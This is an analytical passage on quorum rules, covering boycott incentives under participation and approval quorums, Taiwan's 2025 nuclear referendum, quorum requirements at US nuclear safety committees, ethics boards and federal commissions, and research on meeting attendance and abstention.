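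- Under a participation quorum of four votes, the proposal fails if the opponent abstains. A no vote brings the total to four and produces a tie, so the proposal now has a 50% chance of passing.
- Under an approval quorum of three yes votes, the proposal fails whether or not the opponent votes.

Under the participation quorum, if the others have cast three votes for a proposal and none against, an opponent who votes no completes the quorum and causes the proposal to pass. Without that vote, the proposal would fail.

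### Individual voters and organised parties

An opponent's vote can also defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass, so voters have to weigh the two possibilities. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, do this for a large electorate in which nobody knows exactly how many people will be able to vote. Under a participation quorum, the benefit to an opponent of voting is proportional to

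(probability that the quorum is already met and yes leads by exactly one vote) − (probability that turnout is one vote short of the quorum and yes leads by more than one)

If all other opponents abstain and many supporters turn out, yes cannot lead by exactly one vote, so the first probability is zero. The second is positive, so an opponent's best response is to abstain too. A boycott by all opponents is therefore always an equilibrium in this model, although there may be others in which opponents vote.

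Under a participation quorum, a boycott can defeat a reform that has more supporters than opponents, or pass one that has more opponents than supporters. With a quorum of 30% of the electorate, a reform that 20% support and 15% oppose would pass if all of them voted, but it fails if the opponents stay at home, because turnout is only 20%. If 32% support the reform and 40% oppose it, a boycott lets it pass, because the supporters meet the quorum on their own. Maniquet and Morelli consider a boycott plausible in the second case if support is only slightly above the quorum, since opponents may hope that turnout will fall just short.

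With an approval quorum, an opponent's vote can never help the reform, and in the basic model everyone with a preference votes for what they want. Maniquet and Morelli conclude that a designer should choose an approval quorum even if the aim is high participation. However, their proof compares quorums set at the same percentage, and an approval quorum of 30% is stricter than a participation quorum of 30%. In the example with 20% in favour and 15% against, the reform also fails under the approval quorum, even though nobody boycotts the vote. The advantage of the approval quorum is that it prevents the other mistake, in which a reform passes against the wishes of a majority.

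*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models the same problem with organised parties. A reform party and a status quo party each spend money to get their supporters to the polls, without knowing how many supporters they have. The paper gives a numerical example of how the parties respond to a participation quorum.

| Participation quorum | Spending, status quo party | Spending, reform party | Expected turnout | Chance that reform passes |
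|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At a quorum of 25%, the status quo party stops campaigning and hopes for a low turnout. The reform party then spends more and wins more often than it would without a quorum, so a rule meant to protect existing arrangements makes change more likely. At a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is below the quorum, although it would be 50% without one. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. To avoid it, they recommend setting the quorum at less than half the desired turnout, which in this example means 12% for a target of 40%.

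Such a calculation requires knowing how voters and parties will respond. Zwart (2010), in *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome*, shows that a quorum can in theory make the result match the preference of the whole population, but considers the assumptions too unrealistic for practical use.

Herrera and Mattozzi found that their analysis also applies to approval quorums, which seems to contradict Maniquet and Morelli. The results differ because of who decides whether to take part. In Maniquet and Morelli's basic model, an individual voter loses nothing by voting no. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, a party has to pay for its campaign, and the money is wasted if the yes side will miss the approval quorum anyway. An approval quorum removes the danger that opponents help the yes side by voting no, but they may still stay away to save effort.

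Some measures have failed because their opponents did not vote. From 1997, the US state of Oregon required 50% turnout for local property tax measures. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count by Foley in which 141 of 1,117 measures failed because of this rule. Half of those would have passed if enough additional opponents had voted to bring turnout to 50%. In Italy, the Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain from a 2005 referendum on embryo research and fertility treatment. About 88% of those who voted wanted to remove the limits on research, but turnout was about a quarter, so the referendum failed.

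### Experiments with groups of nine

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns each voter's preference and so knows what absent voters wanted, which records of real votes don't show. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recruited 144 students at the University of Heidelberg and put them in groups of nine, the size of the committee in our example. In each of 48 rounds, the computer assigned every student to support either change or the status quo. Students knew their own side and the probability that any other group member shared it.

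The students then stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a random cost in the same range, and a student voted if the cost was no higher than the stated amount. Each member of the winning side received 600 points. Some rounds had no quorum, and others had either a participation quorum of four votes or an approval quorum of three votes for change.

Average turnout was 53.8% without a quorum, 47.0% with the approval quorum and 39.9% with the participation quorum. Turnout fell because fewer supporters of the status quo voted. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues counted an offer of zero points as a boycott because a student who made one would almost never vote. When supporters of the status quo expected to be a narrow majority, fewer than 1% boycotted without a quorum, compared with 22% under the approval quorum and 61% under the participation quorum.

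The difference between the two quorums is less certain than it appears from these figures. Members of each group influenced one another over 48 rounds, so their choices were not independent. When Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues treated each group as a single observation, most differences in willingness to vote between the two quorums were no longer statistically significant, but the drop compared with having no quorum remained.

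In their next experiment, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019, *What are the best quorum rules?*) put 216 students in 24 groups of nine. Students now received 25 points for voting, whatever the result. About a quarter of them drew a voting cost lower than this reward, so they gained by voting regardless of the outcome, like citizens who vote out of duty.

This time the two quorums had clearly different effects, even with groups as the unit of analysis. When supporters of the status quo expected to be in a large majority, 66% of them voted with no quorum rule, 58% with the approval quorum and 39% with the participation quorum. When they expected to be in the minority, the approval quorum had no significant effect on their turnout, but the participation quorum still kept many of them away.

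The experiment also tested a rejection quorum, under which four votes for the status quo blocked a change even if five people voted for it. When all nine vote, this is the same as requiring six yes votes. But under a rejection quorum, opponents have to turn up to block a proposal, and more of them did so when they expected to be outnumbered.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues used the average voting rates to calculate how often the status quo would win. The table shows their figures converted into the chance that the result goes against the majority of the nine.

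| Members preferring the status quo | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum made the wrong result more likely in every row. The approval and rejection quorums protected majorities that preferred the status quo and hindered majorities that wanted change, much as a higher threshold does. A committee that considers false approvals worse than false rejections may want that bias, but it has no reason to want a participation quorum, which sometimes helped the minority that wanted change.

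Evidence from national votes is consistent with this experiment. In an earlier study, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães examined referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that now belong to the European Union. They found that participation quorums reduced turnout by up to 14 percentage points and that approval quorums had no visible effect. Countries choose their own rules, though, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap in turnout.

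### Taiwan's vote on the Maanshan reactor

On 23 August 2025, Taiwan held a referendum on restarting the Maanshan nuclear power plant. The plant's second reactor, the last one operating in Taiwan, had stopped on 17 May when its 40-year licence expired, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. The referendum asked whether the plant should restart if the authorities confirmed that there were no safety concerns, which left the safety judgment to the authorities.

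Taiwan's 2025 nuclear referendum failed although 74% of valid votes were in favour. About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, on a turnout of 29.5%, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan nuclear referendum fails despite majority support* (2025). Under Taiwan's law, a referendum passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of eligible voters, as Focus Taiwan's *4th Nuclear Power Plant referendum defeated* (2021) noted about an earlier vote. A quarter of the electorate in 2025 was about 5 million people, so the yes side was about 660,000 votes short.

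This was an approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of yes votes regardless of turnout. Another 660,000 no votes would have raised turnout to about 33% without changing the result. World Nuclear News nevertheless blamed low turnout, and TVBS News referred to a "participation threshold".

With the same votes, the restart would have passed under a participation quorum of 25%. The 4.34 million yes votes were only 21.7% of the electorate, too few to meet the quorum alone, but the 1.51 million no votes would have taken turnout past 25%. Opponents who voted would therefore have helped the restart pass. Many of them might have stayed at home under such a rule, however, so the votes cast under the actual rule cannot establish what the result would have been.

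The small number of no votes does not prove that opponents organised a boycott. Under the approval quorum, staying away only saved them the time it takes to vote, and they could expect to win without voting if the yes side fell short. *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, by Li, Ho and Chen, points to a simpler explanation, voter fatigue, since a major round of recall elections had taken place less than a month earlier and Taiwan had already voted on another nuclear plant in 2021. Opponents of nuclear power won the 2021 referendum outright, with 52.8% of the vote.

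Most of those who voted wanted to restart the Maanshan plant, but the National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform called the result unrepresentative because turnout was so low (*Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*). After the vote, the president said that Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe (Dalton, 2025, *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor*). In November 2025 the economics ministry found that restarting two nuclear plants was feasible (World Nuclear Association, *Taiwan, China*, news list).

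### From mass votes to small committees

One person's decision to stay at home often matters in a committee of nine, though it almost never does in an electorate of 20 million. If the committee's quorum is seven and the other eight members each attend with probability 0.8, there is a 29% chance that exactly six of them come and the ninth member decides whether the committee reaches its quorum. With a quorum of five, the chance that the ninth member decides this is under 5%.

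A boycott is also easier to organise in a small committee, where three members can agree on one by telephone, than in a national vote, where it takes a campaign. In the Heidelberg experiments, students could not talk to each other and did not know who was on which side. Committee members can often talk beforehand and know each other's positions, so they can tell more accurately when their absence would block a decision.

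On the other hand, colleagues notice who is missing. The chair can call another meeting, and whoever appointed the absent members can ask them why they did not come. An absent member also gives up the chance to question the staff and change other people's minds. Students who abstained in the first experiment lost only the chance to affect the count, but those who abstained in the second also gave up the 25 points for voting. The second experiment is the closer comparison because attending is part of a committee member's job.

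The students also had fixed preferences, while members of a safety committee are supposed to be looking for the right answer. If the members agree about how bad each kind of error would be, none of them has a reason to hide evidence by staying away. They have a reason when they disagree about this, or when one member is convinced that the others are about to approve something dangerous. Such a member may see breaking the quorum as a legitimate way to prevent a false approval, and may be right about the danger.

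A committee that expects boycotts can set its approval threshold as a share of its full membership and keep the attendance quorum low. If approval requires six yes votes out of nine members, opponents gain almost nothing by leaving the room. However, absences due to illness or travel also count against the proposal. At 80% attendance, the committee rejects 61.5% of safe systems under this rule, compared with 27.0% when everyone attends. Requiring five yes votes instead lowers false rejections to 35.5% but raises false approvals from 0.8% to 4.2%.

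## Quorum rules at safety and infrastructure bodies

An ordinary quorum of five lets any five members decide, even if all five work for the same manager. A composition quorum also restricts which members can make up the five. In the United States, review committees at nuclear power plants and ethics boards that approve research on people have long used composition quorums.

### Review committees at nuclear plants

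A US nuclear plant usually has an onsite review committee, made up of the plant's own managers, and an offsite safety review committee that is further removed from the plant's operations. For decades the rules for both were in the plant's technical specifications, a part of its operating licence that the operator cannot change without the NRC's approval.

Under the NRC (1992) specifications for the two South Texas reactors, the onsite committee has six members, one each from engineering, operations, chemistry, health physics (radiation protection), quality assurance and maintenance. The plant manager appoints them, picks one as chair and receives their advice on nuclear safety. A quorum is the chair "or his designated alternate and three other members including alternates", but "no more than two alternates shall participate as voting members" at any one time.

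The cap on stand-ins means that at least two of the four people at the smallest valid meeting must be regular members. Without it, all four could be stand-ins, who might know little about the committee's earlier decisions. A plant manager who wanted a particular answer could also use stand-ins to replace doubters. Requiring a chair makes somebody responsible for how the meeting runs. The quality assurance member may not be the chair, probably because quality assurance staff check other people's work and would otherwise be checking decisions they had led.

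These rules ensure a better balance of disciplines in the committee's membership than at its meetings. A quorum consists of the chair and any three of the five other members, which allows ten combinations if no alternates attend. Each discipline other than the chair's is missing from four of the ten, so the committee could discuss radiation doses to workers without its radiation specialist.

Another plant's specifications, also published by the NRC, list 11 members by job title, including the station superintendent, who is the chair, and the shift superintendent. The limit is again two alternates, but here the chair appoints them, which gives the chair some control over who votes.

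As a further safeguard, the standard quorum wording for offsite committees allows only a minority of the quorum to have line responsibility for operating the plant. People with line responsibility are in the chain of command that runs the reactor, so they have to explain a long shutdown to their superiors.

The effect of this limit depends on how biased the line managers are. Suppose five members meet, three yes votes are enough for approval, and line managers vote yes whatever the evidence. The other members each judge correctly with probability 0.7, as in the earlier examples.

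| Line managers among the five | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 34.8% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

The minority limit excludes the last row, in which the line managers can approve anything by themselves. It still allows two line managers, and the committee then needs only one more yes vote, so it approves about two thirds of unsafe proposals. Requiring four yes votes instead of three would reduce this to 21.6%, but false rejections would also be 21.6%. Real line managers are unlikely to be so one-sided, and they know the plant better than anyone else on the committee, which is a good reason to limit their number instead of excluding them.

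In 1993 NRC staff reviewed the part of the specifications that contained such rules, according to the NRC's *Content of Standard Technical Specifications, Section 5.0, Administrative Controls*. Many operators later moved their committee rules into their quality assurance programmes, which they can change without the NRC's prior approval as long as the change does not reduce their commitments. The offsite committees still exist under various names. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes a Nuclear Safety Review Board there made up of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the operating organisation.

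### Research ethics boards

In the United States, a research ethics board is called an institutional review board (IRB). It must approve most federally funded research on people before the research starts, so its vote is binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020), a board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and somebody with no connection to the institution, although one person can fill two of these roles.

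Unless a study qualifies for a faster procedure, Section 46.108 requires the board to review it at a meeting attended by a majority of the board's members, "including at least one member whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas". To be approved, the study then needs yes votes from a majority of the members present.

The regulation requires a nonscientist to be present, so researchers cannot judge other researchers' work without a layperson in the room, but the nonscientist has no veto. On a board of five, three members make a quorum, and two of them can approve a study even if the third, the nonscientist, votes against it. The regulation does not require the unaffiliated member to attend, so everyone at a valid meeting may work for the institution whose research they are judging.

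The chair does not have to attend either, unlike at the South Texas plant. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), explains that UAMS boards could legally meet without a chair but not without a nonscientist. In practice, a chair or alternate chair attends every meeting. As with the named expert in the earlier example, a board with several nonscientists is less likely to lack a quorum than a board with one.

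Ethics boards also use alternates. The nuclear specifications limit how many alternates may vote, whereas the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) expects an alternate to have a background comparable to the absent member's. A scientist should therefore not stand in for a nonscientist. An alternate can take over for part of a meeting, for example when the regular member withdraws because of a conflict of interest, and may vote only in that member's place.

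Some boards also apply a composition rule to individual studies. Under UAMS's *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), if nobody present has the right background to review research on a particular type of participant, staff postpone the study's review to a later meeting. The regulation lets a board consult outside experts, but they may not vote.

Under the UAMS policy, a meeting can lose its quorum partway through if members leave early, the nonscientist is absent, or members with conflicts of interest withdraw. The board must then stop voting until it has a quorum again. If members come and go but enough remain, the minutes must record that the quorum was maintained. A recused member does not count towards the quorum, unlike in the parliamentary practice that Allen described.

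A board that cannot meet may also hold up research that has already started. Many studies need a fresh review at least once a year, and federal rules allow no grace period after an approval expires, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The study therefore stops by default. After a federal investigation, Howard University in Washington adopted a policy that lets research continue without approval only if stopping it could harm the participants. For example, patients who depend on an experimental drug might be worse off if their treatment ended because too few board members came to a meeting.

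### How often ethics boards break the rule

In that investigation of Howard University, OHRP found that the university's board had approved research on 27 April 2011 at a meeting that never had a quorum. OHRP's letter, published by HHS, also reports that minutes from 2013 did not consistently record recusals and that some vote totals included members who had withdrawn. A reader of those minutes could not be sure that a majority of eligible members had voted yes.

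OHRP holds that "any actions taken at these meetings that required a quorum were not valid". Its letter to Howard is dated May 2015, four years after the meeting. By then, researchers could have finished a study that never had valid approval. OHRP accepted the university's remedies, which included revised quorum procedures and a new form for minutes. OHRP's list of typical violations includes only one other letter about a missing quorum, sent to Tata Memorial Hospital in 2013.

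The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects boards that review trials of drugs and medical devices. In November 2015 it sent a warning letter to a hospital board at Monmouth. RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the board had reviewed research without a majority present and had sometimes lost its quorum when a member had a conflict of interest. FDAnews' *Warning Letter Hits IRB Over Allegedly Poor Controls* reports four meetings without a quorum between 2012 and 2014.

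The frequency of such breaches is harder to establish, because the published counts mostly combine them with other problems. *A study of warning letters issued to institutional review boards* (Bramstedt and Kassimatis, 2004) examined the 52 warning letters that the FDA sent to ethics boards between January 1997 and July 2004. Thirty of them (58%) cited problems with membership, quorum or conflicts of interest, according to *Review warning letters to prepare for audits* (2005), an article about the study. However, the FDA sends warning letters only to boards with serious problems. The same article gives a figure of about 200 FDA inspections of ethics boards a year. At that rate, the FDA would have carried out about 1,500 inspections in the period, and the 30 letters would represent 2% of them.

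In fiscal year 2023, the FDA inspected ethics boards 72 times and issued written observations after 15 of those inspections. The problems included meetings without a majority and meetings without a nonscientist, but the FDA did not count these separately, so at most 21% of the inspections found a quorum breach.

Two FDA summaries for 2024 differ on quorum problems. The FDA's analysis of written observations covers 96 inspections, 17 of which led to observations. It lists vote counts that did not match the number of people present and minutes with the wrong attendance, but not missing quorums. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, which covers 86 inspections that the agency finished classifying that year, includes the lack of a majority among the common observations. Of those inspections, 78 required no action, six led to a request for voluntary correction and two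 led to official action. An FDA summary for 2017 to 2020 also shows quorum problems at committees that oversee research with radioactive drugs.

An inspector reading old minutes can tell that a board lacked the majority it needed for a quorum only if the minutes list who attended. A board that did not record attendance may therefore receive a citation for bad records instead of for an invalid vote.

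The number of citations also depends on how often regulators investigate. Figures from the health department's inspector general, reported by the campaign group Public Citizen, show that OHRP received 487 allegations of rule-breaking between 2000 and 2003 and investigated 195 of them, or 40%. Between 2012 and 2015 it received 456 allegations and investigated 22, or 5%. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* lists 17 active cases in the first quarter of fiscal year 2019 and three in the first quarter of 2026, when institutions still sent the office 183 incident reports. Citations could therefore fall even if boards broke the rule as often as before.

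These figures also do not show whether a quorum leads to better decisions. In *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*, Weil, Rooney, McNeilly and colleagues (2010) reviewed 235 letters to 146 institutions and warned that these institutions were not a random sample of the more than 10,000 that OHRP supervises. Most had come to OHRP's attention through a complaint or another sign of trouble. They also described the regulations as a minimum that does not guarantee ethical research.

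A useful study would compare injuries to participants in research approved with and without a quorum at otherwise similar boards. Even then, the effect of the quorum would be hard to isolate, because boards that ignore quorum rules tend to have other faults that could also lead to harm. At Howard, OHRP also found that the board had let approvals lapse, approved studies without enough information about consent, and not always made the required findings for research on children.

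### New Process Steel and the two-member labour board

An ethics board without a quorum can usually try again at its next meeting, but a government commission with too many empty seats may have to wait months or years for new members. That gives the commission a strong reason to look for a way around the rule. The National Labor Relations Board tried one, which led to *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, the 2010 Supreme Court case that put the 600 decisions mentioned earlier in doubt.

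The labour board has five seats and a quorum of three. Its statute also lets it delegate its powers to a group of three or more members, any two of whom are a quorum of the group. In December 2007 the board had four members, two of whom were about to leave. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, including one of the departing members. After the two left, the remaining two decided cases for 27 months, arguing that they were still a quorum of the group.

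New Process Steel, a company that had lost before the two members, challenged their authority. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, held that a group must keep three members to retain its delegated powers. The two-member quorum let a group act when one of its three members was ill or recused, but not when the third seat was empty. Otherwise, a board could use a temporary group to avoid the three-member requirement permanently. The dissenters, led by Justice Kennedy, replied that the statute's words allowed two members of a properly created group to act, and that Congress had wanted the board to keep working.

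The Court ruled on the board's legal authority and did not find that the two members had decided cases badly. The members came from different parties and issued decisions only when they agreed. Their two votes would have been a majority in a group of three, so a third member could have changed the result only by persuading one of them. The main argument for requiring a third member is that such persuasion might prevent what Bednar and Phillips call a deliberative error. The 600 decisions do not show how often such errors occurred.

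An approval committee is stricter when two members must both agree than when it decides by a majority of three. If each member is right 70% of the time, two members who must agree approve 9% of unsafe systems and reject 51% of safe ones, while a majority of three approves 21.6% of unsafe systems and rejects the same share of safe ones. Losing the third member would therefore make approvals rarer and somewhat more reliable, as long as the committee still required two yes votes.

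### Delegation to staff

The Court expressly left open whether a board's earlier delegations to its staff remain valid after it loses its quorum. In *UC Health v. NLRB* (2015), a federal appeals court let the labour board's regional directors continue to supervise union elections while the board had no quorum. Delegation to staff is therefore legally safer than delegation to a shrinking group of members, although this depends on each agency's statute.

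FERC, the federal energy regulator, relied on this kind of delegation in 2017. It has five seats and needs three commissioners for a quorum. On 3 February, shortly before a resignation left it with two, the commission issued an order giving its staff additional powers to accept or suspend filings for new electricity and gas rates, make the rates subject to refund, extend deadlines and approve unopposed settlements. Contested decisions, including approvals for disputed gas pipelines, had to wait until two new commissioners arrived in August.

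The order mattered because electricity rate filings take effect by default if FERC does not act. Without a quorum or a delegation, nobody could have suspended an unreasonable rate, and customers might have had to pay it without refund protection. The order let staff prevent this while leaving the final decision to a later commission. A body that refuses applications by default has less need for such an order, because losing its quorum mainly harms applicants.

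The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility with several nuclear reactors, has a nine-seat board with a quorum of five. The board lost its quorum in spring 2025 when President Trump dismissed two directors, leaving four in office. Power stations kept running under authority the board had already given to managers. Under the board's practice, the remaining directors could keep established operations going but could not start new programmes or change the utility's direction. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed four new directors, enough to restore the quorum.

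Delegation is less useful when an agency's main job is to provide its members' judgement. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews US counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members, leaving one. Staff could continue work on existing projects, but the board could no longer adopt reports or recommendations in its own name. Two of the removed members sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, and the board still had no quorum at the end of the year.

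These cases differ in how much of the missing members' work could wait. FERC's staff could preserve the commission's options on rates, and TVA's managers could follow existing plans. Neither arrangement produced a new judgement on a disputed proposal, and the delays do not show whether the full bodies would have decided well.

### The three-member rule at the NRC

For a quorum at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Title 42* of the United States Code requires "at least three members present", whereas an archived copy of the NRC's internal procedures from 2008 requires three participating members for a vote. The difference matters when a commissioner attends but is not participating because they have withdrawn from the case.

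After a dismissal and a resignation, the NRC had only three commissioners for much of the second half of 2025. That was just enough for a quorum, so a single recusal could have prevented a vote. If each commissioner independently had an 80% chance of being available, the chance of reaching a quorum would fall from 94% with five in office to 51% with three. The Senate confirmed two more commissioners in December 2025, enough to bring the commission back to five members.

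A commission is also less accurate when only the minimum number of members take part. If each commissioner is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is wrong in 16.3% of cases with five members and 21.6% with three. A fixed quorum of three prevents a further decline. If approval required three yes votes however many members attended, three commissioners would have to be unanimous. They would approve only 2.7% of unsafe proposals but reject 65.7% of safe ones.

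## Mandatory attendance, abstention and turnout

A quorum rule does not require any particular member to attend. Some committees require every member to attend, or forbid abstention so that everyone present must vote. A committee can also require members to study the papers beforehand, although this is harder to enforce because a secretary can record attendance and votes but not who has read the test report.

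### Who attends when attendance is voluntary

People deciding whether to attend a meeting weigh the trouble of going against the difference they expect to make. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a meeting that settles on a compromise between the views of whoever attends. People with moderate views expect a result close to what they want, so they stay at home. People with extreme views have more to lose if only the other side turns up.

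For example, suppose nine people have to agree on how many months of testing a new reactor needs. Their preferred figures are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10. The meeting adopts the median, the middle figure among those who attend, or the average of the two middle figures if an even number attend. Each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the result and their own figure, plus 3.5 if they attend.

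In equilibrium, the people who prefer 5, 6 and 7 months stay away and the other six attend. The attendees' two middle preferences are 4 and 8 months, so the result is the midpoint, 6 months. If the person who prefers 8 stayed away, the result would fall to 4 and their dissatisfaction would rise from 4 to 16, so attending is worthwhile for them. If the person who prefers 7 attended, the result would rise to 7, but their dissatisfaction would fall by only one unit.

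The result is six months, which suits the moderates, only if both sides turn up in equal numbers. If each person who intends to come has a 10% chance of missing the meeting because of a mishap, such as a flat tyre or a sick child, the numbers are unequal 41% of the time, and the result is then at most four months or at least eight. If all nine people had to attend, with the same risk of mishaps, the result would be at least two months away from six in fewer than 1% of meetings.

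Osborne and colleagues prove that this risk remains in a large population, because even then only a few people find it worthwhile to attend. They describe two successive hearings on fishing rules in Rhode Island. Conservation-minded sport fishers outnumbered commercial fishers at one hearing and were outnumbered at the other. The policy changed from protecting fish to catching more of them, although the population of fishers was the same.

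Low attendance is also an old problem. In Athens in the fifth century BC, about 30,000 citizens were eligible to attend the assembly, but the evidence suggests no more than 6,000 did. In the next century the city began paying people about a day's wage to attend. Aristotle wrote that absenteeism had been common before the payments, despite the council's efforts to get citizens to come.

The original paper claimed that the number of people attending is always even under certain conditions, but two other economists found a counterexample. In a reply also titled *Meetings with Costly Participation*, Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004) accept that the number can be odd. When it is odd, one person at the meeting holds exactly the view that prevails, so not everyone who attends is an extremist. There is still a range of moderate views on one side of the result that nobody at the meeting holds.

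### A test on clam fishing

To test the theory, a researcher has to know the views of people who stayed away. *Meetings with costly participation* (Turner and Weninger, 2004) estimates these views for firms in the clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. It covers 87 firms and 19 meetings about the annual catch limit between 1990 and 1998. Any firm could attend, but only 27 ever did.

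A firm's assets indicate what limit it would prefer. Firms that own boats and processing plants want a high limit so that they can keep them busy. Firms that own quota, the right to catch a share of the total, may prefer a lower limit because scarcity raises the price of quota. Turner and Weninger placed each firm on a scale with the formula

(bushels handled − bushels of quota owned)/(bushels handled + bushels of quota owned)

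where "bushels handled" is the amount the firm caught or the amount it processed, whichever is larger. The scale runs from −1 for a firm with only quota to +1 for a firm with none. What firms argued for at the meetings mostly agreed with their position on the scale.

Firms near either end of the scale attended more often than firms in the middle, even after Turner and Weninger allowed for size and distance. An average firm had an estimated 1.2% chance of attending a given meeting. A typical move towards owning more boats and less quota raised that chance by 1.1 percentage points, and an equal move the other way raised it by 0.5 points. The effect appeared only in years when the catch limit was low enough to restrict fishing. In other years quota was worth little, so the firms had nothing to disagree about. This supports the theory, because if specialised firms simply liked meetings more,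 they would have attended more often every year.

Firms that owned only quota do not fit the pattern. They had the most extreme position on the scale, yet 42 of the 49 never attended. Turner and Weninger suggest that these firms had less at stake because they were small, and that their owners may have stayed away because fishermen resented absentee quota owners. Extreme views may therefore increase attendance only among people who have enough at stake and do not expect a hostile reception.

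The study also provides less evidence about decisions than about attendance. The firms could speak but not vote. A statistical test of whether their attendance changed the catch limit was inconclusive, but minutes and interviews suggest that it sometimes did. In one year, staff recommended raising the limit for surf clams by 5%, but the council that sets the limits raised it by 10%, mainly at the industry's request.

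Unlike these firms, members of an approval committee are appointed and expected to attend. A yes-or-no vote also leaves less room for compromise than a vote on a catch limit. The theory applies better when a committee sets conditions, such as the length of a test or a reactor's maximum power, at meetings that members can easily skip.

### Fees and duties on company boards

Company boards are closer to approval committees because directors have a duty to attend. In the United States, listed companies must publicly name directors who attended fewer than 75% of their board and committee meetings. This standard is modest, because if each of nine members attended exactly 75% of meetings, independently of the others, the committee would reach a quorum of seven only 60% of the time.

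Bank directors face extra pressure to attend meetings. Under one regulator's handbook, examiners may criticise individual directors for poor attendance, and a Federal Reserve training course teaches that active participation requires 100% attendance. Yet Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings*, found that 35 large US bank holding companies reported an attendance problem for 9.4% of directors in an average year between 1986 and 1999. In their earlier sample of large companies, most of them outside finance, the figure was 3.1%.

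This difference does not show that pressure from regulators reduces attendance. Fixed pay for bank directors averaged about $32,000 a year, compared with $86,000 in the other sample, although some bank directors also received pay from subsidiaries. As Adams and Ferreira point out, attendance might have been even worse without the pressure. The regulators' demands may also have had little effect because directors with poor attendance records were no more likely to leave the board than those with good ones.

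Bank directors attended more often when they received a higher fee for each meeting. The average fee was about $1,200, and the results suggest that another $1,000 could halve the chance of an attendance problem. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, found the same pattern among listed companies between 1996 and 2003. They were surprised that a fee of about $1,000 could matter to such wealthy people.

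Companies choose their own fees, however, and a board that cares about attendance may both raise the fee and press its members to come. Adams and Ferreira adjusted for some such influences in their work on non-bank companies, but a fee that a company chooses is weaker evidence than one assigned at random. The 75% rule also hides improvements above that threshold, so a director who goes from 80% to 100% looks the same in the data as one who stays at 80%.

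A rule change can provide a better test if it affects only some companies. In China, the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges adopted different attendance requirements for directors. Song, Tian and Liao use this difference in *External regulation, independent director attendance and governance effects* to study companies listed there from 2006 to 2017. They compare changes over time at the two exchanges, which removes any influence that affected both equally, such as a national recession, but not one that affected only one exchange.

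Only 10% of 1,400 US companies still pay directors a fee for attending board meetings, according to Pearl Meyer's *Boards strike meeting fees amid rising workloads*. Many companies have moved the money into an annual retainer, which is simpler to administer, but a director who misses one meeting usually loses no pay.

It is harder to establish whether better attendance improves decisions. *Attendance of board meetings and company performance* (Chou, Chung and Yin, 2013) found that companies in Taiwan did better when directors often attended in person, and worse when representatives often attended in their place. But well-run companies may attract diligent directors, so attendance may not be the cause.

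If the nine-member committee requires six yes votes for approval, raising attendance from 80% to 95% lowers the average harm per proposal from 0.35 to 0.27, almost the level for full attendance. False rejections fall from 61.5% to 35.4%, while false approvals rise from 0.8% to 2.0%. This assumes that members who attend only because of a fee or a duty are as good at judging proposals as the others.

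### When an uninformed member should abstain

If members who attend reluctantly have not read the papers, their votes may make decisions worse. In 1996 Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that some voters do better to abstain, even if voting is no burden to them, because of what economists call the swing voter's curse.

Suppose three members decide whether to approve a reactor by a majority of votes cast. One has studied the inspection file and knows whether the reactor is safe. The other two have not read the file but believe, from past proposals, that there is an 80% chance the reactor is safe. If both vote yes, they approve it however the informed member votes, and they are wrong one time in five. If both abstain, the informed member decides and the committee is always right.

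Two yes votes from uninformed members change the result only if the informed member votes no, which happens only when the reactor is unsafe. These votes are therefore wrong whenever they change the result, even though each uninformed member might think a yes vote is reasonable because it will probably be correct.

The effect is smaller if the informed members also make mistakes. Suppose seven of the nine members are right 70% of the time, the other two know nothing, and the committee decides by simple majority. If the two abstain, the committee is right 87.4% of the time. If they vote at random, it is right 84.2% of the time. If they both copy the chair, who is one of the seven, it is right only 81.8% of the time, because the chair in effect has three votes.

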